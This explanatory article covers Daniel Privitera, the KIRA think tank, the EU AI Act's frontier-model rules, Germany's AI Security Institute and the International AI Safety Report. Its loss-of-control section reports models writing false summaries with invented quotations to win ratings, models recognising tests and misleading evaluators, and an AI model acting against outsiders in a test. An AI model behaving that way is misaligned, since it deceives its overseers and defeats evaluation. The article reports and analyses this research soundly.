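# Daniel Privitera on the International AI Safety Report and the EU's rules for frontier AI

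## Privitera, the KIRA Center and the case for binding rules on the strongest models

Daniel Privitera is the founder and executive director of the KIRA Center, a small AI policy think tank in Berlin, and is best known for work on two documents with many authors. Privitera was lead writer of the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the science on AI risks. The report had 96 expert co-authors and the support of 30 countries, according to the non-profit Founders Pledge in *Daniel Privitera*. Privitera was also a vice-chair for the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, according to the AI & Data Summit's speaker biography, *Daniel Privitera*.

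In November 2023, before either document existed, the interviewer in Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) introduced Privitera as a doctoral candidate at Oxford who had just started a think tank. That month, Privitera and Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who later chaired the safety report, published an essay in TIME on how to have AI progress together with safety and democracy. In December, Bengio (2023), in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, prepared for a US Senate forum, thanked Privitera and twelve other people for their feedback.

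### What KIRA is and who pays for it

KIRA, short for Zentrum für KI-Risiken und -Auswirkungen (centre for AI risks and impacts), is a non-profit limited liability company. It has filed its aims and finances in a public register since January 2024, as groups that lobby the German parliament and government must. In its latest entry, Lobbyregister's *Kira* (2026), KIRA says it aims to help politicians and the public understand modern AI and to get science, politics, business and civil society to discuss it together. Its three lobbyists are Privitera, Philip Fox and Anton Leicht.

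The register works in bands, so exact sums are not public. Set beside the figures for 2023 in KIRA's entry as it stood in April 2024, Lobbyregister's *Kira* (2024), the 2025 figures look like this:

| | March to December 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on lobbying | €20,001–30,000 | €110,001–120,000 |
| Lobbying staff (full-time equivalents) | 2.00 | 2.25 |
| Donations in total | €70,001–80,000 | €170,001–180,000 |
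| of which GTR Foundation | €30,001–40,000 | €110,001–120,000 |
| of which Reinhard Wiesemann | €10,001–20,000 | €30,001–40,000 |
| of which Mercator Stiftung | not listed | €10,001–20,000 |

KIRA is a very small operation by the standards of Brussels or Berlin lobbying. It depends heavily on one donor, the GTR Foundation, which supplied between 61 and 71 per cent of its donations in 2025. No AI company is among the named donors. KIRA has to name only donors who give more than €10,000 and more than a tenth of the total, but unnamed donors gave at most about €30,000. KIRA reported no public grants above €10,000 in either period.

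KIRA declares three policy aims. It wanted binding rules for general-purpose AI in the EU's AI Act, and it wants a German AI Security Institute and more computing capacity for AI in Germany. The AI Act rules came first and faced the most organised opposition.

### The fight over foundation models

The AI Act is the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission's 2021 draft imposed heavier duties on uses that could do more harm. That approach works for a product with one job, such as a driver-assistance system, which is KIRA's own example in Lobbyregister's *AI Act* (2026). It works much less well for a general-purpose AI model, which can do many kinds of task, like the models behind chatbots. The same model can draft contracts and debug code, and hundreds of companies may build products on it that its maker never hears about. "Foundation model" was a rival term in 2023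 for roughly the same thing, emphasizing that others build on the model.

The European Parliament, the member states' governments and the Commission negotiated a common text of the AI Act in closed talks called a trilogue. In November 2023 the talks got stuck on foundation models. Germany, France and Italy wanted to keep these models out of the strict rules and let developers regulate themselves under some supervision.

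Bitkom, the main association of the German digital industry, backed the three governments. Its president, Ralf Wintergerst, argued the case in Bitkom's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023), a press statement of 23 November. He mainly opposed graduated rules, which would put heavier duties on bigger models. He argued that size does not measure risk, so graduated rules would abandon the principle of regulating by risk, on which the whole law rested. He also objected that a model's provider cannot foresee everything that other companies will build with it, let alone prevent all the harm. He warned that Europe would drive AI companies and experts abroad, and pointed to the EU's data protection law, which after five years still left firms unsure what it required.

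Privitera gave the opposing view the next day in *AI Act*, the Table.Media interview already mentioned, which the journalist Corinna Visser (2023) headlined "We should limit strict rules to the strongest AI models". This position is narrower than "regulate foundation models" and would leave most developers, including most European ones, outside the strict tier. It was the same graduated approach that Wintergerst had called a wrong turn. Privitera also argued in the interview that Europe would harm itself by letting developers in the United States write their own rules.

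KIRA called for transparency and evaluation duties on the providers of general-purpose AI, not only on the companies that use it. The best argument for this is that providers can see more of a model than the companies that build on it. A firm that builds a recruitment tool on somebody else's model can test the tool on job applications, but it has no access to the training data and usually cannot change the underlying model. If the law puts every duty on that firm, the firm is responsible for defects it cannot find, and many other firms have to run the same tests on the same model.

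Wintergerst's point about unforeseeable applications is true, but it supports a weaker conclusion than Bitkom wanted. A provider cannot know how a recruiter will use its model, but it can know whether the model gives usable help with a cyberattack, because that depends on the model itself. This is a reason to have the provider test the model and the builder test the product, not to drop the provider's duties. The objection about size is harder to answer, and the negotiators never fully answered it.

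### The compromise and its threshold

In December 2023 the negotiators agreed on two tiers of binding duties. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to the companies that build on the model, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training content. These duties are lighter for open-source models. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as models "with systemic risk", must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The three governments did not get their exemption, but part of their idea survived in the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that providers can use to show they comply.

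KIRA then lobbied the German government to approve the deal in the Council, where the member states vote. The European Parliament adopted the law on 13 March 2024. The law is close to what Privitera had asked for in the interview, but that is no evidence that Privitera caused it. The Parliament had wanted binding rules for these models before KIRA had much influence.

To sort models into the upper tier, the negotiators took the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training. Above 10^25 operations, a one followed by 25 zeros, the law presumes that a model belongs there. A standard approximation gives the number for a given model:

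training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. The factor of six arises because, for each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to produce a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

Take two models, each of which trains on about 15 trillion tokens (1.5 × 10^13):

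- With 400 billion parameters: 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations.
- With 7 billion parameters: 6 × (7 × 10^9) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^23 operations.

The larger model is at 3.6 times the threshold. The smaller one is at about a sixteenth of it, and its developer would need about 240 trillion training tokens to cross it. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens reaches the threshold at about 111 billion parameters. The threshold therefore depends on training data as well as size, so a mid-sized model can cross it with enough data, although Wintergerst's phrase suggested that only size matters.

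The number measures training effort. For similarly built models, more training effort has generally meant more ability, and ability is at least related to how much damage a model could do. One big practical advantage of the number is that a developer knows it roughly before training starts. Test results come only after the model exists, and a developer can influence them by choosing the tests.

Counting training operations misses a good deal, though. A developer who finds a method that needs half the operations can build an equally capable model at half the count. Such improvements arrive constantly, so a fixed threshold corresponds to a different level of capability every year. A small model can also gain much of a large one's skill by training on its answers. The Act's count covers part of that gap because it includes the operations used to generate synthetic training data. It excludes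 the operations a model uses to reason through a problem once it is in use, which have accounted for a growing share of developers' progress since late 2024. The count also doesn't reflect who uses the model or for what, which was Bitkom's original complaint.

Under the law, a provider whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that it is an exception. The Commission can put a model below the threshold into the upper tier, based on factors such as its abilities and number of users, and can change the threshold itself. A crude number is defensible as a trigger for a closer look, since the result can be corrected afterwards. Bitkom was right that operations are a poor measure of risk, but it did not offer a better one that anybody could apply before a model was finished.

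### Computing capacity

KIRA's other two aims concern what the German state can do for itself. In September 2025 the federal digital ministry held a public consultation on a national strategy for data centres, and KIRA submitted a 31-page study under the organisation's name. On 21 September it sent the study to members of parliament, the Chancellery and five ministries. According to KIRA's summary in the lobby register, the study starts from estimates of how demand for computing will grow over the next few years. KIRA proposes pooling political responsibility for data centres, which several ministries share, speeding up planning and building permits, and making data centres more secure against attack.

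The call for faster data centre permits fits a little oddly with the picture of KIRA as a group that wants to restrain AI companies, since the industry asks for the same thing. Five days before KIRA sent the study, Privitera gave a twenty-minute keynote at a Bitkom conference in Berlin. Its title, *Towards a Better Environment for Frontier AI in Europe* (AI & Data Summit, 2025), is consistent with that call. By then Privitera was at least on speaking terms with Bitkom, which had fought graduated rules in 2023.

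### A German AI Security Institute

An AI Security Institute is a state body that tests and studies advanced AI and advises the government. Britain founded the first in 2023. Privitera supported the general idea in October 2024 in *Germany needs bundled expertise in AI*. Privitera and Leicht (2024) complained there that other countries were quickly setting up AI security authorities and hiring top technical people, while Germany showed far too little of that determination.

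The worked-out proposal came from two of Privitera's colleagues. Fox and Leicht (2025), in *Warum Deutschland ein AI Security Institute braucht*, an article in the newsletter Tagesspiegel Background on 17 March, gave the institute three tasks at most:

1. to spot new AI trends and their political consequences early,
2. to advise the federal government on AI and national security,
3. to do technical research on threats to national security that AI makes possible.

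KIRA sent the article to the Chancellery and three ministries the same day, so it counts as the organisation's position, but Fox and Leicht wrote it.

Fox and Leicht argue mainly that without its own experts, Germany has to hope that Washington or London will share what their institutes find out, and share it in time. Even a willing partner needs someone in the German government who can judge the information and act on it. The European AI Office, the Commission unit that enforces the rules for general-purpose models, cannot fill the gap because it has no mandate for national security. Fox and Leicht also claim that Britain is the third force in global AI policy partly because of its institute. This is the weakest step in the article, since they offer no evidence for it and Google DeepMind's presence in London would explain Britain's standing about as well.

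Fox and Leicht wanted the institute only to advise and do research, leaving regulation to the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal telecoms and energy regulator, which was to supervise the market under the AI Act. They reasoned that companies talk more openly to a body that cannot fine them. This is plausible, but they do not discuss the drawback that a body without powers sees only the models that companies agree to show it.

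They proposed that the institute be a GmbH, an ordinary limited company, owned by the federal government. Their model was SPRIND, the federal agency for breakthrough innovation, which has that form and can act faster than a normal authority. For the budget, they pointed to Britain's roughly €60 million a year. In its register entry for this aim, Lobbyregister's *AI Security Institute* (2026), KIRA also asks that the institute be exempt from the rule that stops publicly funded bodies from paying better than the federal civil service. The exemption matters because the people such an institute needs can also work for AI companies. KIRA also wants the institute to get access to classified material in time.

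After more than a year with no visible action, the National Security Council, a cabinet body under Chancellor Friedrich Merz, decided on 8 June 2026 to found an institute. Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) reported that the institute is to pool the state's capacity to analyse what modern AI models can do and what risks they carry. It formally started in Berlin on 31 August, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026).

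It is hard to tell how much KIRA had to do with this. Germany had already signed a declaration in Seoul in 2024 in favour of such institutes, and German researchers had published an open letter asking for one. Industry had also come to support the idea. *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026), a June position paper from the industry association Bitkom, argued that the government lacked an adequate picture of frontier models, the most capable ones of the day. It cited the hacking abilities of Anthropic's model Mythos, which probably did more to win support for an institute than any think tank did.

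Germany's institute so far also only partly matches the one Fox and Leicht described. Like theirs, it has a purely non-regulatory mandate, Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026) report in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*. But it began as a "virtual" institution, a core of existing staff at the Federal Office for Information Security, which covers security, and the Bundesnetzagentur, which covers safety. So half of it sits inside the regulator that KIRA wanted to keep it separate from. Its planned remit is also wider than the one KIRA proposed. The government wants the institute to assess the opportunities of AI along with the risks, and to share its findings with business and civil society.

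The institute's legal form is still open. Pralle and colleagues lean towards the federally owned GmbH, for reasons of pay and flexibility similar to KIRA's. In late October 2026 the government told members of parliament that it had no concrete plans yet for the institute's long-term organisation, staffing or funding and would build it up step by step, according to the Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026).

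## How the International AI Safety Report was written amid expert disagreement

The International AI Safety Report began at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where the governments present agreed to support a shared survey of the science on advanced AI. Britain, as host, commissioned Yoshua Bengio to produce it and supplied the secretariat, according to the UK government (2025). Britain's AI Security Institute ran the secretariat.

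The writers worked to the summits' timetable. The interim version, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), had 75 contributors and was ready in May 2024 for the summit in Seoul. The full version, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), had 96 and came out in January 2025, about two weeks before the Paris summit. Its writers stopped taking in new evidence on 5 December 2024. Between then and publication, OpenAI announced test results for its o3 model that were well above those of any earlier model in programming and scientific reasoning, so Bengio added a note telling readers that AI had improved since the writing ended.

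### Who decided what

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), which set the rules for the work, gave the chair, Bengio, the final say on the report's scope, writers and content, including its wording. He appointed a writing group to draft the text and senior advisers to guide the drafters. Thirty governments, the EU and the UN each nominated someone to an advisory panel, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, also nominated someone for the full version. The panel commented on drafts but had no veto. If its members could not agree, Bengio decided, and anyone who still objected could have that view printed in the report.

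In a press release, the UK government named the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, as an inspiration for the rules. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, but one scientist had the final say over the AI safety report.

Privitera was lead writer of both versions, a title that does not appear in the rules. The writing group grew from 16 people for the first version to 29 for the second, including Philip Fox from KIRA. Sören Mindermann, of Bengio's institute Mila in Montreal, was scientific coordinator and later scientific lead. Under the rules, neither he nor Privitera could overrule Bengio on any sentence. It is unclear how Privitera and Mindermann divided the work, and Privitera seems to have said little in public about the drafting or the summits.

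Bengio and Privitera had written a TIME essay together, published in the month of the Bletchley summit, so the chair and the lead writer of a policy-neutral report had both already taken a public position on AI policy. The range of views among the other contributors partly offsets this. Sayash Kapoor, who was in the writing group for the full version, and Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser, are Princeton computer scientists who argue that nobody can meaningfully put a probability on catastrophe from human-level AI, because there is no past data. Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known scientists warning of such a catastrophe, were also senior advisers.

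Bengio kept companies out of the interim version to avoid conflicts of interest, then invited them to submit evidence. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft were among the firms that reviewed the full version.

The report recommends no policies because the rules forbid it. The writers explain that policymakers should be the ones to weigh opportunities against risks and decide how cautious to be about a risk that remains unclear. The report also leaves out most of AI's benefits, which such a decision would need to take into account. And it is hard to imagine a panel with nominees from the United States, China and the EU agreeing on recommendations.

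Both versions carry a disclaimer that the text does not represent the views of the chair, any individual writer or adviser, or the governments that supported it. The report is therefore poor evidence of Privitera's own views.

### How the text handles disagreement

The rules required the writers to state where experts agree, where they disagree and why. Comparing the two versions shows how the writers did this.

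| | Interim version, May 2024 | Full version, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Some experts find it implausible, some likely, and some see "low-likelihood risks" that matter because they are so severe | The same three camps, but the third now sees a "modest-likelihood risk" |
| Pace of progress | Some experts think a slowdown is "by far most likely", others think extremely rapid progress is possible or likely | Progress could be "anything from slow to extremely rapid" |
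| Biological weapons | "No strong evidence" that current systems pose this risk | Recent systems show "some ability" to give guidance on reproducing known weapons |

The biology row is the easiest to explain, since new test results came in between the two versions. Loss of control, a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, is harder to explain. Both versions report broad consensus that AI systems of the time lacked the abilities for it, so the dispute is entirely about future systems. The full version reports some progress in relevant skills, such as planning and programming, but it does not explain why "low" became "modest". Neither version gives a probability for its term, whereas the IPCC uses "likely" only for a probability of at least 66 per cent. A minister who reads "modest-likelihood" can't tell whether that means one chance in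 five or one in a hundred, or how many experts hold each view.

The change on the pace of progress is more subtle. The interim version's headline finding described two groups of people, one of which might be wrong, while the full version's headline made a claim about the future. The new claim is useful to a government that has to plan for the whole range of outcomes, but it is very hard to refute because almost any outcome short of a standstill fits it.

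One panel member, Ireland's nominee Ciarán Seoighe, recorded dissent in the interim version. Seoighe found the general tone "excessively negative" and worried that readers would think the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, which could undermine the report's effect on policymakers. Seoighe also called the lack of human rights assessments a significant omission and wanted later editions to cover regulatory approaches, which would have been awkward under the neutrality rule.

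The full version has no section for differing views, but the panel may still have disagreed, because recording an objection was optional. Its opening pages state that AI helps people and organisations most of the time, and one of its key findings is that people's choices determine AI's future. These statements may be a response to Seoighe, although the interim version had already made the second point.

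### The evidence dilemma

What should a government do while the experts disagree? The report has a name for this problem, the "evidence dilemma", and the reasoning goes like this:

1. AI can improve in jumps, and some risks arrive with the jump. Cheating with AI in education went from negligible to widespread within a year.
2. The faster a risk arrives, the harder it is to manage afterwards and the more preparation is worth.
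3. While the evidence is incomplete, nobody can be sure whether the risk will arrive, or whether it already has.
4. A government therefore has to choose before the evidence is in, and both choices can be mistakes.

A government that acts early may adopt measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but waiting may leave society unprepared or make it too late to do anything. On loss of control, the International AI Safety Report says that waiting until the risk is obvious might not leave enough time if AI progress is extremely rapid and AI systems commonly hide that their goals differ from their developers'.

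Waiting is a good strategy when the evidence arrives before the serious harm. Evidence of cheating came early enough for schools to adapt after a bad year or two. With an engineered pathogen, the first conclusive evidence might be an outbreak. The dilemma is therefore much more serious for some risks than for others, and the report's general wording makes this slightly less clear.

The report names two arrangements that "may reduce" the dilemma. The first is an early warning system, in which a company or government decides in advance which test result will trigger which safeguard. For example, it might decide that a model able to help a novice make a weapon needs stronger protection against theft. This avoids months of argument after the result comes in. The second requires developers to provide evidence that a model is safe before they release it. Missing evidence then delays the release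 instead of delaying the rule, as it normally does.

Both arrangements depend on good tests, which the International AI Safety Report says are scarce. Existing tests often miss hazards because test conditions differ from the real world. If the tests miss a dangerous ability, the warning never goes off. If developers must prove safety, a strict regulator could block every release, because no known method gives strong guarantees. In practice, the regulator has to accept a weaker standard of proof, which reopens the argument about how much evidence is enough. The report describes both arrangements without recommending either.

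### Does a demand for evidence favour doing nothing?

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue that requiring a high standard of evidence for any regulation makes that evidence harder to get. Stephen Casper was also one of the safety report's writers.

They first argue that the existing evidence is biased towards finding no problem. Companies choose what they disclose. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also tend to study what is easy to measure, and a disaster that hasn't happened yet leaves no data. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, launched successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986. The companies that face regulation also employ or fund many of the researchers. A government that waits for proof therefore depends on information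 that the industry largely controls.

Casper and colleagues compare this with tobacco, where industry allies were still asking for more evidence in 1965. The comparison is a bit unfair. By then the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, so the industry was denying existing evidence. The evidence for loss of control is thin, and a sceptic who points this out isn't necessarily stalling.

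More usefully, Casper and colleagues distinguish between two types of regulation. Substantive rules, such as a ban on deploying an AI system in a certain way, limit what developers may do with it. Process rules govern how developers do their work, for example by requiring them to register large models, assess their risks or report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because these rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures, none of which depends on knowing in advance which risk is real.

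This makes the dilemma much less serious, because it treats all early measures alike. An unnecessary registration duty makes some companies fill in forms, while an unnecessary ban deprives people of a useful product.

Casper and colleagues are too quick, though, to call the downside of process rules practically negligible. That is plausible for registration, their main example, but much less so for an independent audit of every large model. They answer the complaint about burdens by saying that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to do the most demanding items. That is a good answer for those three companies but a weak one for a smaller competitor, unless a threshold exempts it. They answer the worry that disclosure duties lead to tougher rules later by saying that this would happen only if the disclosed facts persuaded policymakers.

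### Or does it license rules against imaginary harms?

Critics on the other side think governments are already too ready to act on speculation. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that policymakers should not base decisions on speculative estimates of future AI risk. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants no new kind of regulation until researchers understand AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds beyond that of existing computer systems. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, arguing that regulation has to be based on empirical evidence.

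The worry about the evidence dilemma is that its reasoning works for any imaginable harm that is sudden and terrible enough. There is never evidence of such a harm beforehand, and it might always be too late afterwards.

The writers partly answer this objection. They take into account the harm of acting too early, and they don't claim that it is smaller than the harm of acting too late. They also say that loss of control would require future systems to have abilities that let them undermine human control, and to use those abilities. Researchers can look for evidence of both. But a government still can't tell from this how much evidence is enough, so that part of the objection stands.

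Casado's test also has a practical problem, because measuring a model's marginal risk requires access that the model's developer controls. Unless developers have some duty to grant access or publish results, the research that is supposed to come before regulation may never happen.

The two sides disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. Casper and colleagues criticise a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers, seven of whom, including Bommasani, also worked on the safety report. But Bommasani and his colleagues ask for a high standard of evidence only where policy is "highly committal", which easily allows for reporting duties. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after the veto, quotes the evidence dilemma at length and concludes that carefully tailored policy can speed up the science. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether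 light duties will stay light, and whether anything heavier is justified before a serious harm has occurred.

### Governments and the second edition

Governments praised the report more than they used it. In a joint foreword to the full version, British and French ministers called it a landmark. The Paris summit in February 2025 was supposed to discuss the report but did not, according to the computer scientist Alistair Knott's lecture slides, *2025 AI Safety Report*. US Vice President JD Vance told the summit that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety", Axios (2025) reported. The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's declaration, according to Tech.co's *US and UK Fail To Sign AI Safety Declaration*. The declaration was separate from the report, which Britain continued to fund and staff.

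Privitera had a smaller role in the second edition. The contributor list in Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) names Privitera as special adviser to the chair and Mindermann as scientific adviser for the planning phase, from February to July 2025, and both as consultants after that. Stephen Clare, an independent researcher, and Carina Prunkl of the French research institute Inria took over as lead writers. KIRA stayed involved in the drafting through Fox, one of four core writers, and less directly through Leicht, an informal reviewer.

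and, more loosely, through Leicht, an informal reviewer.

The new edition, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), came out on 3 February 2026, ahead of a summit in Delhi. It keeps the evidence dilemma, but the danger it describes in acting early is now that governments entrench measures that don't work. It concentrates on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities and drops bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, partly to avoid duplicating the work of a new UN scientific panel.

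The United States gave feedback on earlier drafts of the 2026 edition but declined to sign the final version, Bengio confirmed. It is unclear whether it objected to the content or was simply pulling out of international agreements, as it did elsewhere that winter. The 2025 panel had included Saif Khan of the US Department of Commerce, whom the previous administration had nominated. In 2026 the number of countries with a nominee fell from 30 to 29 because the United States no longer had one. China kept its nominee, and the big American developers still took part, with Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the reviewers.

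The US absence matters most for the report's claim to give governments a common starting point, since most leading developers are American. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the evidence US federal regulators receive through public comments, still lists among the difficulties of regulating AI the lack of a single body able to form expert consensus.

The division of work with the UN resembles what outside researchers had proposed. IAPS's *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, a 2024 paper from a US think tank, praised the speed of the British-led process but criticised its narrow scope, limited set of participants and short mandate. The version published by the Carnegie Endowment (2024) recommended a broad process under the UN alongside a yearly report on advanced AI, led by independent scientists and with a permanent institutional home. The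 UN panel now exists, and its first report informed a meeting of all 193 member states in Geneva in 2026, according to Brookings. The yearly report does not seem to have found a permanent home, since Britain's institute and Mila still supplied the secretariat for the 2026 edition.

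## What the 2025 report said about AI's risks, and how its open questions look now

The full report of January 2025 groups the risks of general-purpose AI by how the harm comes about. In malicious use, somebody wants to do harm and AI helps. In a malfunction, the system does harm that nobody wanted. Systemic risks arise because so many people and companies use AI, even if each system works as it should. Bengio and the writers noted that the AI Act means something else by "systemic risk". The 2026 edition keeps the three categories but covers fewer risks:

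| | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content that harms individuals, manipulation of public opinion, cyberattacks, biological and chemical attacks | AI-generated content and crime, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks |
| Malfunctions | Unreliability, bias, loss of control | Unreliability, loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Labour market, research gap between countries, market concentration and single points of failure, environment, privacy, copyright | Labour market, human autonomy |

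The categories overlap. Suppose a chatbot reveals a patient's health records from its training data. Nobody intended this, so it is a malfunction by the report's definition, but the report lists privacy among the systemic risks. The label matters a little because it can affect who is expected to act. A developer can fix a leaking model, but nobody in particular is responsible for a systemic risk.

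Some of these harms, such as scams and sexual deepfakes, were already common when the report came out. The experts disagreed mainly about risks from systems that nobody had built yet, so their views depended largely on how quickly they expected AI to improve.

### The pace of progress

Some experts expected developers to build AI that roughly matched humans on most intellectual tasks by using more data and computing power and refining known methods. Others thought this approach had limits that no amount of computing power could overcome, because the models partly memorise patterns and lack causal reasoning. Bengio's report had evidence for both views. The best score on a mathematics benchmark called MATH rose from about 5 per cent in 2021 to 94.8 per cent in 2024, achieved by OpenAI's o1 model. But a preview version of o1 lost 17.5 per cent of its accuracy on primary school word problems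 when researchers added irrelevant sentences.

The report also estimates how fast the inputs were growing. Computing power for training the leading models rose about fourfold a year, and algorithms became about three times as efficient. Over three years, that gives:

- computing power: 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 times as much
- algorithms: 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times as efficient
- together: 64 × 27 = 1,728 times the effective computing power

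This doesn't make a model 1,728 times as capable, because each further improvement takes a multiple of the computing power the last one took. The figure for algorithms is also quite uncertain. If the true rate were twofold a year, the total would be 64 × 8 = 512.

Most of the growth in computing power came from higher spending. Each year a dollar bought about 1.35 times as much computing as the year before, so developers had to roughly triple their spending annually to get the fourfold increase. The writers thought this pace was feasible until about 2030, when the largest training runs would use some 10,000 times as much computing as the one for GPT-4, the leading model of 2023. After that they expected shortages of money, chips, electricity or data to slow the growth. A chip factory takes three to five years to build, the largest training runs of 2030 would need 1 to 5 gigawatts of power,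 and developers might run out of human-written internet text by then.

In his late note on OpenAI's o3 model, Bengio admitted that until recently he had thought the model's result on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning, was out of reach. OpenAI announced a score of 87.5 per cent on that test with a very large computing budget. It also announced 71.7 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, and 25.2 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which earlier models had scored about 2 per cent. Bengio took these results as a sign that "inference scaling", which lets a model compute for longer on each problem, could overcome earlier limits. It offered developers a way forward even if training data ran short.

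That is roughly what happened. In *International AI Safety Report 2025*, an October update, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) attributed the year's gains mainly to inference scaling and to training that rewards correct solutions, more than to bigger models. They reported that the best models' time horizon had grown from 18 minutes to over two hours within a year. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR (November 2026) put the time horizon at up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

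FrontierMath went the same way. When its hardest tier came out in July 2025, the best model scored about 5 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version in September 2026, according to QbitAI (September 2026) in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

Progress since the report has therefore been at the fast end of its range, and the experts who expected existing methods to stall have predicted poorly so far. A model with a 27-hour time horizon still fails half the time on tasks of that length, so it can't be relied on to finish a three-day job alone. Most of these tests also have checkable answers, which the new training methods reward, although METR found improvement on hard-to-score tasks too. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) still considered a slowdown, steady progress and dramatic acceleration all plausible up to 2030. That range is reasonable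 because electricity and capital remain limited, but the slow scenario is much less well supported than it was in January 2025.

### Loss of control

Loss of control could happen passively if people stopped checking a system's decisions because they trusted it or because it worked too fast to follow. Competition would push others to do the same. Most of the debate is about active loss of control, in which a system works against attempts to supervise it or shut it down.

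Bengio's report lists ten abilities that could make this possible if an AI system had some combination of them. They include carrying out long plans, deceiving people, hacking, and copying itself to other computers. Nobody knows which combination would be enough, because that also depends on what the system can access and what safeguards surround it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers tests of some of these abilities, including simplified versions of self-replication and AI research.

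A system could use such abilities against people because somebody instructed it to, or because its trainers rewarded the wrong thing. In one experiment, people had too little time to check a model's summaries before rating them, and the model learned to write false but convincing ones with invented quotations.

An AI system can learn the wrong thing even when it is rewarded correctly. Researchers rewarded a game-playing system for picking up a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the system ignored it and went to the old spot. The worry is that a system could similarly learn to behave well only while somebody is watching. In January 2025 there was little evidence on how likely that was.

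There is also a mathematical argument that a capable system with the wrong goal would have a reason to escape control, because most goals are easier to reach if nobody can interfere. Some of the main models behind this argument rest on the false assumption that training is equally likely to produce every goal that fits the training data. It's also unclear whether today's systems have goals in this sense. The argument is a reason to take the risk seriously, but it doesn't show how probable the risk is, and the experts' estimates ranged from implausible to likely.

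Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make the best-known sceptical case in *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations change slowly. They also think people can control an AI system without first giving it the right goals, because companies can restrict its access, monitor it and build in fail-safes, as they do with other software. They argue that a system that dangerously misreads its instructions would fail at simple tasks long before anyone trusted it with important work.

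This is a good argument against the idea of a single machine suddenly seizing power, but it works less well if a system passes the small tests because it can tell that they are tests. Bengio and colleagues reported in October 2025 that some models in laboratory experiments had recognised that they were being evaluated and had misled evaluators about the models' abilities or aims. By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* reported that an Anthropic model had acted against outsiders during a test, although no harm resulted.

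None of this amounts to loss of control as the report defines it, with no clear way to regain control. But the report's broad consensus that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control was about the models of late 2024. It would be a mistake to apply it unchanged to models that can do a day's work on their own.

### Open-weight models

Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. Supporters of open release argue that this lets independent researchers find flaws, lets people adapt models to languages that big companies neglect, and gives poorer institutions models they could not afford to build. Google's Gemini, for example, cost an estimated $191 million in computing alone. Critics reply that users can also remove the safeguards and train the model further for harmful purposes.

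A company also can't undo the release of a model's weights. If it finds a dangerous flaw in a model it hosts, it can replace the model for everyone, but it can't recall copies people have downloaded. The International AI Safety Report pointed out that even Llama 3.1 405B, a leading open-weight model of 2024, fits on a USB stick.

By 2025 there was broad agreement that a release should be judged by the marginal risk it adds to what already exists. That risk depends on the type of harm. An early study found that chatbots from 2023 gave people no real advantage over the internet in finding information relevant to biological weapons. Open image generators, by contrast, led to a significant increase in sexual abuse images of children.

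Judging each release only by its marginal risk can let the total risk grow too large. If every release adds only 10 per cent to the existing risk, each one looks acceptable, but ten in a row multiply the risk by 1.1^10, or about 2.6. To prevent this, the report says companies or regulators must first set a limit on the total risk they will tolerate.

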